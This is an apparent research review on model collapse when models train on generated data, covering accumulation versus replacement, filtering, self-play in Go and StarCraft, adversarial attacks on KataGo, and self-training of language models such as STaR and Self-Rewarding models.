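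Compositional structure rose until generation 3 and then fell well below its starting level. Guo and colleagues measured it as the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in form. A test of how well the models interpreted new combinations of familiar words showed the same pattern, so the rise was probably not a quirk of the first measure.

One explanation for the initial rise is that the first few generations removed irregularities from the original text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another run from artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. They conclude that this rules out the explanation, though an increase of 0.02 is modest evidence. Filtering passages by how well they served other tasks kept the final score at 0.48, while discarding passages at random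 made little difference.

The early rise fits other theoretical work. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simplified model in which successive learners settle on structured data and stay there. The result doesn't yet cover nonlinear networks such as language models, where the structure didn't last.

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, questions whether rarity is the main factor. Liu repeatedly trained GPT-2 and four other models on their own output, starting each round from the previous round's weights, and tracked 17 features of the text from generation 0 to generation 10. In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" became 126% more frequent and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more frequent. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

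Liu attributes the pattern to structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations a feature requires. A word like "however" can go into almost any sentence, but a subjunctive requires several correct choices in sequence. If each of three choices becomes 10% less likely, the whole construction becomes 27% less likely. Across all five models, the rate of decline correlated more strongly with depth (0.54) than with rarity (0.23).

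The evidence is weaker for individual models and features. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37, which could be due to chance with only 17 features. Exclamation marks have no structural depth, yet they fell by 99% in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more frequent. Depth and rarity are also hard to separate, because a construction that needs several unlikely choices is unlikely in most contexts.

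Liu's results also show that general measures of complexity can be misleading. Between generations 0 and 10, GPT-2's words became 25% longer on average, its vocabulary more varied and its sentence trees 45% deeper, even as questions and passives were disappearing. The perplexity of each model on its own output fell from 41 to 13, which means that the text had become more predictable to the model that wrote it, not that it had improved.

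## When does training on generated data not cause collapse?

Most early experiments on model collapse *replaced* the training data with newly generated data at each generation. The alternative is to *accumulate* data, so that each generation trains on all the real and generated data so far. In simple models, accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the error doesn't fall as it would with more real data. Much of the dispute over whether collapse is inevitable is about which of these two facts matters more.

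### Keeping the old data

The turning point was a direct comparison of the two methods by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They started with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model fits T real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². Each later generation takes the same inputs, labels them with the current model plus new noise, and fits another model. After n generations, the test errors are

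replace: E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

accumulate: E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In generation n, the model is fitted to n batches of data, all the same size. Fitting only the n − 1 older batches would reproduce the previous model, and fitting only the newest batch would give the previous model plus a new random error. Fitting all the batches together therefore gives the previous model plus 1/n of the new error, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. In the one-line error model, a is still 1, so accumulation doesn't remove old errors, but b shrinks quickly enough for the total to stay finite.

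The table shows the error relative to the first generation. In the middle column, each generation discards the old data but produces n times as much new data to match the size of the accumulated dataset.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7.5 | 1.64 |

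A larger dataset explains much of the benefit, but without the old data the error still grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million weights. They trained each generation from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on stories from earlier generations. Loss on held-out stories rose under replace, and stayed level or fell under accumulate. Generating more stories each time slowed the decline under replace but didn't stop it. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself generated.)

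For diffusion models trained on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations when generated shapes were added to the earlier data. When generated shapes replaced the earlier data, most of the increase in loss came in the first generation trained on them.

The results for images were less reassuring. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. When newly generated images replaced the old data, the generated faces eventually all looked alike. When they were added to the old data instead, the models preserved major differences such as gender but seemed to stop generating rarer details such as glasses, and test error still rose slowly.

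Accumulation also can't correct a mistake that the accumulated data supports. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied the step in which an analyst picks out relevant variables before fitting a model. One of their datasets has 4,088 gene-expression measurements for 71 samples. When each model labels the data for the next, relevant variables can drop out of the selection, and no later model can use them. Accumulation prevents this only if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables ahead of the others, because more data makes a wrong ranking more certain if they don't.

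### Why more data can stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, also from linear regression. They mixed real examples with generated ones whose labels follow a slightly wrong rule. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error on real data is approximately

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the generated share, and c² is the average squared difference between the labels that the wrong rule and the right one would give. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, the errors are:

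| Examples | All real | 1% generated | 10% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

Dohmatob and colleagues write that a generated share of 1% can be enough to cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* puts the figure at 0.1%. In the formula, any fixed share, however small, eventually stops progress. But the floor is proportional to the square of the share, so 1% generated data sets a floor of only c²/10,000, which is too small to matter in many applications.

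Giving the generated examples less weight lowers the floor without removing it. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero.

The result also assumes that the generated data stays equally wrong however large the dataset becomes. If developers used the extra real data to build a better generator, c² would shrink too. In this paper, "synthetic" describes any data that follows a different rule from the test data, which would include systematic mistakes by human labellers.

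Dohmatob and colleagues had a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights write stories, then mixed the stories into the original training set. Models trained on a larger share of generated stories improved more slowly as data was added. The researchers expected progress to level off eventually, but this experiment is better evidence of a slowdown than of a hard limit. In a separate test with only generated stories, larger models did better than smaller ones with fewer than about 10 billion training tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

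These results are compatible with those for accumulation, which prevents runaway error but does not reduce error. After ten generations of accumulating data, the regression model has ten times its original data and 1.55 times its original error. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth.

### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether that outcome counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define collapse by a rise in the loss on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four describe changes in what the model generates: variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or the model invents things that never occur in real data. The eighth defines collapse as additional data helping less than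 it should.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the same result shows collapse. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept adding generated faces to a real dataset, their image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

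Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare cases, but they prove that a repeatedly refitted bell curve moves ever further from the original on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts. The rare cases do disappear, but their loss doesn't cause the growth.

Averaging over many runs also causes confusion. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single run ends up far from the truth, because developers of large models can't afford to average over many runs.

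Schaeffer and colleagues argue that experiments should resemble the way companies train large models on web text. Datasets are growing, filters are improving, and older data remains available when new models are trained. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in loss. They expect models to lose some rare cases and think scaling laws may change, but they don't estimate by how much.

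Several of these researchers also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they aren't neutral in the dispute. Their objection to the replace setup is still convincing for models trained on web text, but less so for a developer that trains each model mainly on a fresh set of its predecessor's answers, because that is much closer to replace.

Calling collapse irreversible seems too strong when developers have kept the original data, because they can train a new model on it. Xie and Hu (2026) nonetheless say in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is generally considered irreversible, and they call it inevitable without real data.

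### How much outside data is enough?

An early stability result came from Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023). They considered a model that repeatedly trains on a mixture of its own output and the same fixed set of real data. The loop is stable near the best solution if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

where λ is the amount of generated data relative to real data, ε is the distance between the best model of its type and the real data, and L and α describe the shape of the loss near the optimum. With a perfect model, ε is zero and λ can be anything below 1/2, so there must be more than twice as much real data as generated data. If Lε/α is 1, there must be more than four times as much. The loop doesn't need any fresh real data.

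This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it won't necessarily collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the theorem assumes each model continues training from its predecessor's weights, and that they know of no leading model trained this way.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, examine what happens when the share of outside data goes to zero. In their model, each generation mixes a fixed real distribution P with the current model's distribution Q:

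Q(t+1) = α(t) P + (1 − α(t)) Q(t)

α(t) is the outside share in generation t, and each generation multiplies the gap between the model and reality by 1 − α(t). Suppose the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They approach zero, but after ten generations only 1/11 of the original gap is left, and the gap keeps shrinking toward zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The outcomes differ because the first series of shares adds up to infinity and the second has a finite sum.

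A loop therefore doesn't necessarily degenerate when its share of outside data goes to zero. Zenil and colleagues correct the claim that this share must stay above some fixed level.

Finite samples add a second requirement because they reduce diversity, much as they narrow a bell curve. If generation t draws N(t) samples and α(t) is its share of outside data, the model still converges to the real distribution if the shares add up to infinity and N(t)·α(t) grows without limit. For shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, sample sizes of 4, 9, 16 and so on are enough.

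The proofs cover only these simple processes, not the training of neural networks. They show that perfect copying changes nothing, unlike copying from finite samples. They also don't apply when something independent, such as a proof checker, judges the output, even if a model generated all the training data. Zenil and colleagues conclude that open-ended self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis". A neural network that builds and tests explicit hypotheses would count as doing this, so the claim is weaker than it sounds.

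*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for bell curves in several dimensions. Any fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse in the long run, and so is a share that shrinks toward zero slowly enough. But the estimate of the mean converges more slowly as the share gets smaller, so more real data still helps over any practical number of generations.

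The outside data doesn't have to come directly from people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can learn entirely from generated data without collapsing if its sources are stable. It collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that receives no data from a stable source.

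### Choosing among generated samples

A filter can also supply outside information. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 270 correct and 140 wrong, so 66% of the filtered data is correct. The data improves because the verifier's decisions add information about correctness that the model's answers alone did not contain. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate adds no such information, no matter how many answers it rejects.

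*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested filtering on transformers that calculate matrix eigenvalues and on language models that summarise news. Training on unfiltered generated data hurt performance in both cases, but filtering with even an imperfect verifier could prevent this.

The verifier's errors limit how much filtering can improve the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that filtering can help at first, but that the model eventually converges to the verifier's estimate. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the images were still clear after 40 rounds with a filter but badly degraded without one.

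Filtering does the most harm when it selects for typical samples. In a large sample from a bell curve, the half closest to the centre has about 14% of the full sample's variance. If only that half is kept and it replaces the previous generation's data, 14% of the original variance remains after one generation and 2% after two. If it is added to the earlier data instead, the variance falls more slowly, to 14% after ten generations and 2% after a hundred. Without the filter, accumulating data with 100 samples per generation would preserve about 98% of the variance on average, however long the loop ran.

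Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. If selection always favours samples near the same target, the variance goes to zero, roughly as a power of the number of generations, even when new data is added to the old data instead of replacing it. The proof assumes that the loop starts close enough to the target.

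Even a careful filter can reduce diversity. For example, a hospital that checks generated patient records against its own might discard realistic records of conditions it rarely sees. Qiao and colleagues reduced this loss by building a shared reference from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records.

Even with a good filter, models may need more data each round to keep improving. In the mathematics experiments in *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on reward-filtered answers improved at first and then got worse when the amount of data per round stayed constant. When the amount increased each round, performance generally rose, and more smoothly, though it still declined somewhat after very long training.

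Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) say in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* that a learned filter can remove the need for sample sizes to grow with each generation. Their filter pulls the model's parameters back towards an estimate from samples already labelled as good, so it relies on a strong external signal. Their convergence proof also assumes that the random error in each generation shrinks to zero, which normally requires growing samples. The evidence that constant sample sizes are enough is therefore mainly experimental, and it comes from simple statistical distributions.

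### When the source of the text is unclear

Developers can keep their old human-written data, but new text from the web has no reliable label of its source. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) treats this problem as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid sentences, from a known collection of languages. The adversary then shows the generator examples one at a time, and the generator must eventually produce only valid sentences that it has not yet seen.

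In the replay version, the adversary may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones. If the generator produces a sentence and later sees it among the examples, it can't tell whether the sentence is valid or only an echo. The table shows when the guarantees from the ordinary game survive:

| What the generator must achieve | Finite collection | Countable collection | Any collection |
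|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed after the same number of examples for every language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Succeed after a number that depends on the language | Yes | No | No |
| Succeed eventually, if every valid sentence appears | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eventually name a whole language with no invalid sentences | No | No | No |

A collection is countable if it can be written as a list, even an endless one. "No" means that for at least one collection, some generator succeeds without replay but none succeeds with it. In the last row, the adversary can replay any sentence from any language the generator has named. Racca and colleagues compare this to releasing a model and letting people reuse its output without restriction.

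For the first row, the solution is to restrict the generator's outputs at the start and ignore examples that repeat them, which resembles data cleaning. The game tests only whether sentences are valid and new, so a generator could win while producing a single narrow kind of sentence. The results therefore provide little evidence about the loss of rare cases.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, avoid having to identify generated text by changing the loss. They observed that a model tends to give higher probabilities to its own text than to unfamiliar text. Their loss therefore ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability p above a threshold γ:

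loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

They tested this in a six-stage loop with small models, including a LLaMA model with about a billion weights. At each stage, the newest model regenerated all the earlier data, and the researchers added a fixed amount of human text. The human share of the data fell from 100% to about a sixth. With the new loss, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much generated data before collapsing.

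Ignoring predictable words in the training loss delays collapse but does not prevent it, and the effect depends on the threshold. In a bell-curve simulation, a threshold of 0.85 substantially delayed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. The method also ignores predictable words that people wrote.

Another approach is to screen a dataset for generated text before training on it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines three signs: a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases, and unusually similar predictability scores from several small language models. Legal, medical and programming text can be mistaken for generated text because it is naturally repetitive. A simple cut-off produced about four times as many false alarms as intended, but better calibration brought the rate close to its target.

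In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found that contaminated data caused no loss of accuracy, but that removing more text than was contaminated risked doing harm. They used text from a single generation of models, so the test can't show the effects of training over many generations.

### Evidence from practice

The best evidence on the planned use of generated data comes from Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which compared more than 1,000 language models, some of them trained on web text that another model had rephrased. With large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on generated textbooks alone gave notably higher losses in many areas. The best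 share of rephrased text was usually around 30%, and generators with more than about 8 billion weights didn't reliably produce better data.

Rephrasing probably works better than free generation because the content still comes from the original text. The experiment covers only one generation, so it shows that generated data can be useful but does not test whether a long loop would be stable. It also does not refute the error floor in *Strong Model Collapse*, since a mixture can reach a given loss sooner and still stop improving at some lower loss.

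Companies use generated data to train current models. NVIDIA, for example, trains its Nemotron models on synthetic personas, according to a source cited in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for generating training data.

By contrast, model developers don't choose or check generated text before it appears on the web. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. They put ChatGPT's output at about a thousandth of all the words people produce. That figure is old and includes private conversations that never reach the web, so it is a poor guide to the share of generated text in a new training set. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an earlier analysis, which found measurable amounts of generated material in LAION-5B, a large collection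 of web images with captions.

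## Why did self-play work in board games, and where did it fail?

Models that train on their own text usually need something besides that text to keep them from getting worse. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, trained only on games against itself, and after 40 days it beat the strongest Go program of its time. Unlike a language model copying its own text, it had a search that found better moves than its network could find alone, and rules that determined who won each game.

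### AlphaGo Zero's loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used a single neural network with two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner. The network starts with random weights, and the loop works as follows:

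1. Before each move, run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by p and v.
2. Choose a move according to how often the simulations tried it.
3. At the end, score the board by the rules. The result z is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Train the network to predict both the search's choices and the result, then play more games with the new network.

The loss for one position is

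(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where π(a) is the probability that the search gives to move a, and the last term keeps the weights θ small.

Each simulation follows the move with the highest Q(a) + U(a). Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and U(a) is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried:

U(a) = k · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

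N is the number of simulations so far, N(a) is how many of them tried move a, and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 simulations and an average value of 0.50. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 9 simulations and an average value of 0.55. A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.65, so the next simulation tries B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, training can push its probability from 0.1 towards 0.75, and the next search starts from a better guess.

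Search greatly improved the network's play. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network therefore always had a much stronger player to imitate, itself with search, and that player improved whenever the network did.

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting program won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The program it produced won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had started from human games. Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

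DeepMind also trained a network on human expert games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi. The resulting program, AlphaZero, reached superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

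### What the rules can and can't correct

AlphaGo Zero did have some outside help. Silver and colleagues list the rules (including legal moves and scoring), the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. People also chose the network's architecture and tuned the search. The rules were the most important external signal, because they supplied a new result for every game and the program could not change them.

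Each new network also had to pass a test before it could generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass by luck only about 2% of the time.

But the rules determine who won the game that was played, which may differ from who would have won with perfect play. If a player in a lost position wins because the opponent blunders, the network learns that the position was good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared self-play results with an oracle that gives the outcome of perfect play, and found evidence that these wins corrupt the training targets. Standard AlphaZero failed badly at perfect play in Connect Four. A version with an additional training signal tied directly to optimal play succeeded, though the signal didn't always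 reduce the number of lost positions that ended in wins.

### Going round in circles

Self-play can also fail even when every result is correct. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always trains to beat its own latest version. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, but the player never improves overall.

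The remedy, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, is fictitious play: each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. Starting from one round of rock, the best reply is paper for three rounds, then scissors for six, then rock for nine (if the player keeps its current move when two are equally good). The runs keep getting longer, but the shares even out:

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's average gain per game |
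|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 32.5% | 35.1% | 32.4% | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 34.0% | 32.8% | 33.2% | 0.008 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The last column is the *exploitability* of the average player, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. It falls towards zero as the average player approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in this game means playing each move a third of the time. The latest version doesn't improve, because it still plays a single move, and an opponent who knows which one can win every game.

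### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources and build armies while seeing only part of the map. Its strategies can beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore trained their program, AlphaStar, in a league that kept frozen copies of past players. It had three kinds of agent:

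- Main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past players, favouring those they often lost to. The other 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

An exploiter's purpose was to expose a weakness that the main agents could then learn to fix, so it didn't have to be a good all-round player. Vinyals and colleagues chose past opponents with probability proportional to (1 − x)^q, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent. With q = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

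They tested the choice of opponents in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races, before adding any exploiters:

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, favouring difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest player only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest player, half difficult past players | 1,540 | 71% |

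Pure self-play came close to the highest rating, but the system was forgetting how to beat its earlier versions, which would have been hard to detect from the rating alone.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's score against the other leagues, with each using its best mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The Elo gains may be somewhat overstated, because the test opponents included early agents, including exploiters, from a full league.

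The full version of AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Human data, as well as the league, helped keep its training stable. Every agent began by imitating human games, and a penalty discouraged it from moving too far from human play. In the simplified setting, removing all human data cut Elo from 1,540 to 149. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar's online opponents didn't know whom they were playing, so its rating doesn't show how it would do against someone who could study it over many games.

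### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go seemed less likely to have this problem. According to one 2020 argument, skilled players in games like Go increasingly fall into a consistent ranking, where A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

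Researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, specifically to beat it. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict its replies. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary got it to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked that method, a new adversary found the "cyclic" attack, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

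The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, yet amateurs beat the adversary, which is the same cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. If the two sides play each colour equally often, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.95, compared with 1 for a player who always chooses rock.

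High exploitability is expected in Go, since nobody can compute perfect play and every program must have some weakness, but KataGo's weakness was surprisingly easy to use. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team then learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

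Self-play probably missed the weakness because both sides used the same network. If the network rates an endangered ring of stones as safe, neither side attacks it, and the mistake never shows up in the results. More search helps only if it happens to follow the right line of play far enough.

### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how newly trained cyclic attacks did:

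| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. More search still helped. The attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work from the research institute FAR.AI. But that version also had a new weakness. In the "gift" attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

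Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. At reasonable search settings, KataGo learned to defeat each adversary it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, still won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made attacks harder.

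All the adversaries in those nine rounds used variants of the cyclic attack. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general principle.

Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test whether the network's architecture caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might misjudge large groups. A transformer can connect distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, though they didn't compare it with another way of training.

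Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But the attacks are hard to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. The researchers suggest generating attacks faster, or training with a population of different strategies, as AlphaStar did.

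Recent games show that a Go program can be very strong in ordinary play and still be vulnerable to exploits. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 series, but had a two-stone head start in the deciding game. A month later, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported a livestream in which former champion Ke Jie said that people could beat top Go programs by deliberately playing strange, weak-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. Ke's remark is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it matches what Wang and colleagues' Go expert had already done.

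## How far can a language model improve by training on its own answers?

In Go, the rules decide who wins, but a language model practising on questions written by people needs another way to tell which of its answers are good. Known solutions provide a check that doesn't depend on the model. Without them, the model can score its own answers or take a majority vote among them, and both methods often work for a while. How far the model improves depends on how reliably its answers are judged and on whether it ever produces a correct one to learn from.

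### Known solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced an early version of this loop:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. A program keeps only the reasoning that led to the known answer.
3. The original model trains on what is left, and the new version attempts all the questions again.

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Training on its own answers raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from 36.6% to 68.8%. GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained on all the correct answers without any reasoning. On school-level word problems, training on its own answers raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds.

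The model stops improving when it no longer solves any new training questions, because a failed question adds nothing to the training set. To get past this point, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning as if it had received no hint. This raised accuracy on the everyday questions to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that was trained on the answers alone. Accuracy on the word problems barely rose, to 10.7%.

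The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass by luck. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right 20% of the time. Sampling more varied answers as a way to solve more questions produced more answers that were correct despite wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023) ran a similar loop, ReST-EM, with Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and kept at most ten correct ones. The largest model scored 41.0% on competition mathematics after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped only a little.

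On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell in the second. Performance on the training problems kept rising in both programming and mathematics, which suggests overfitting. The training set had only 2,342 programming problems, compared with 7,500 in mathematics. A model can learn only so much from a fixed set of questions, even if a program can check any number of answers to them.

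### The model as judge

Many requests, such as "write a polite refusal", have no single correct answer to check against. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in imitation of human ones, and Llama wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the highest-scoring answer more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.

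| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Agreement with human rankings of answers (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

Round 1 trained the model on the human examples, so only two rounds used its own scores. The model got better at both writing and judging answers, even though it received no new examples of judging.

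Some of the gain in win rate may come from longer answers, because GPT-4 decided who won and model judges tend to score longer answers higher. Human judges also favoured the later rounds in blind comparisons, but these judges were the researchers themselves. Accuracy on school-level word problems fell slightly, from 60.3% in round 1 to 57.7% in round 3. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge, and they expected the gains to level off.

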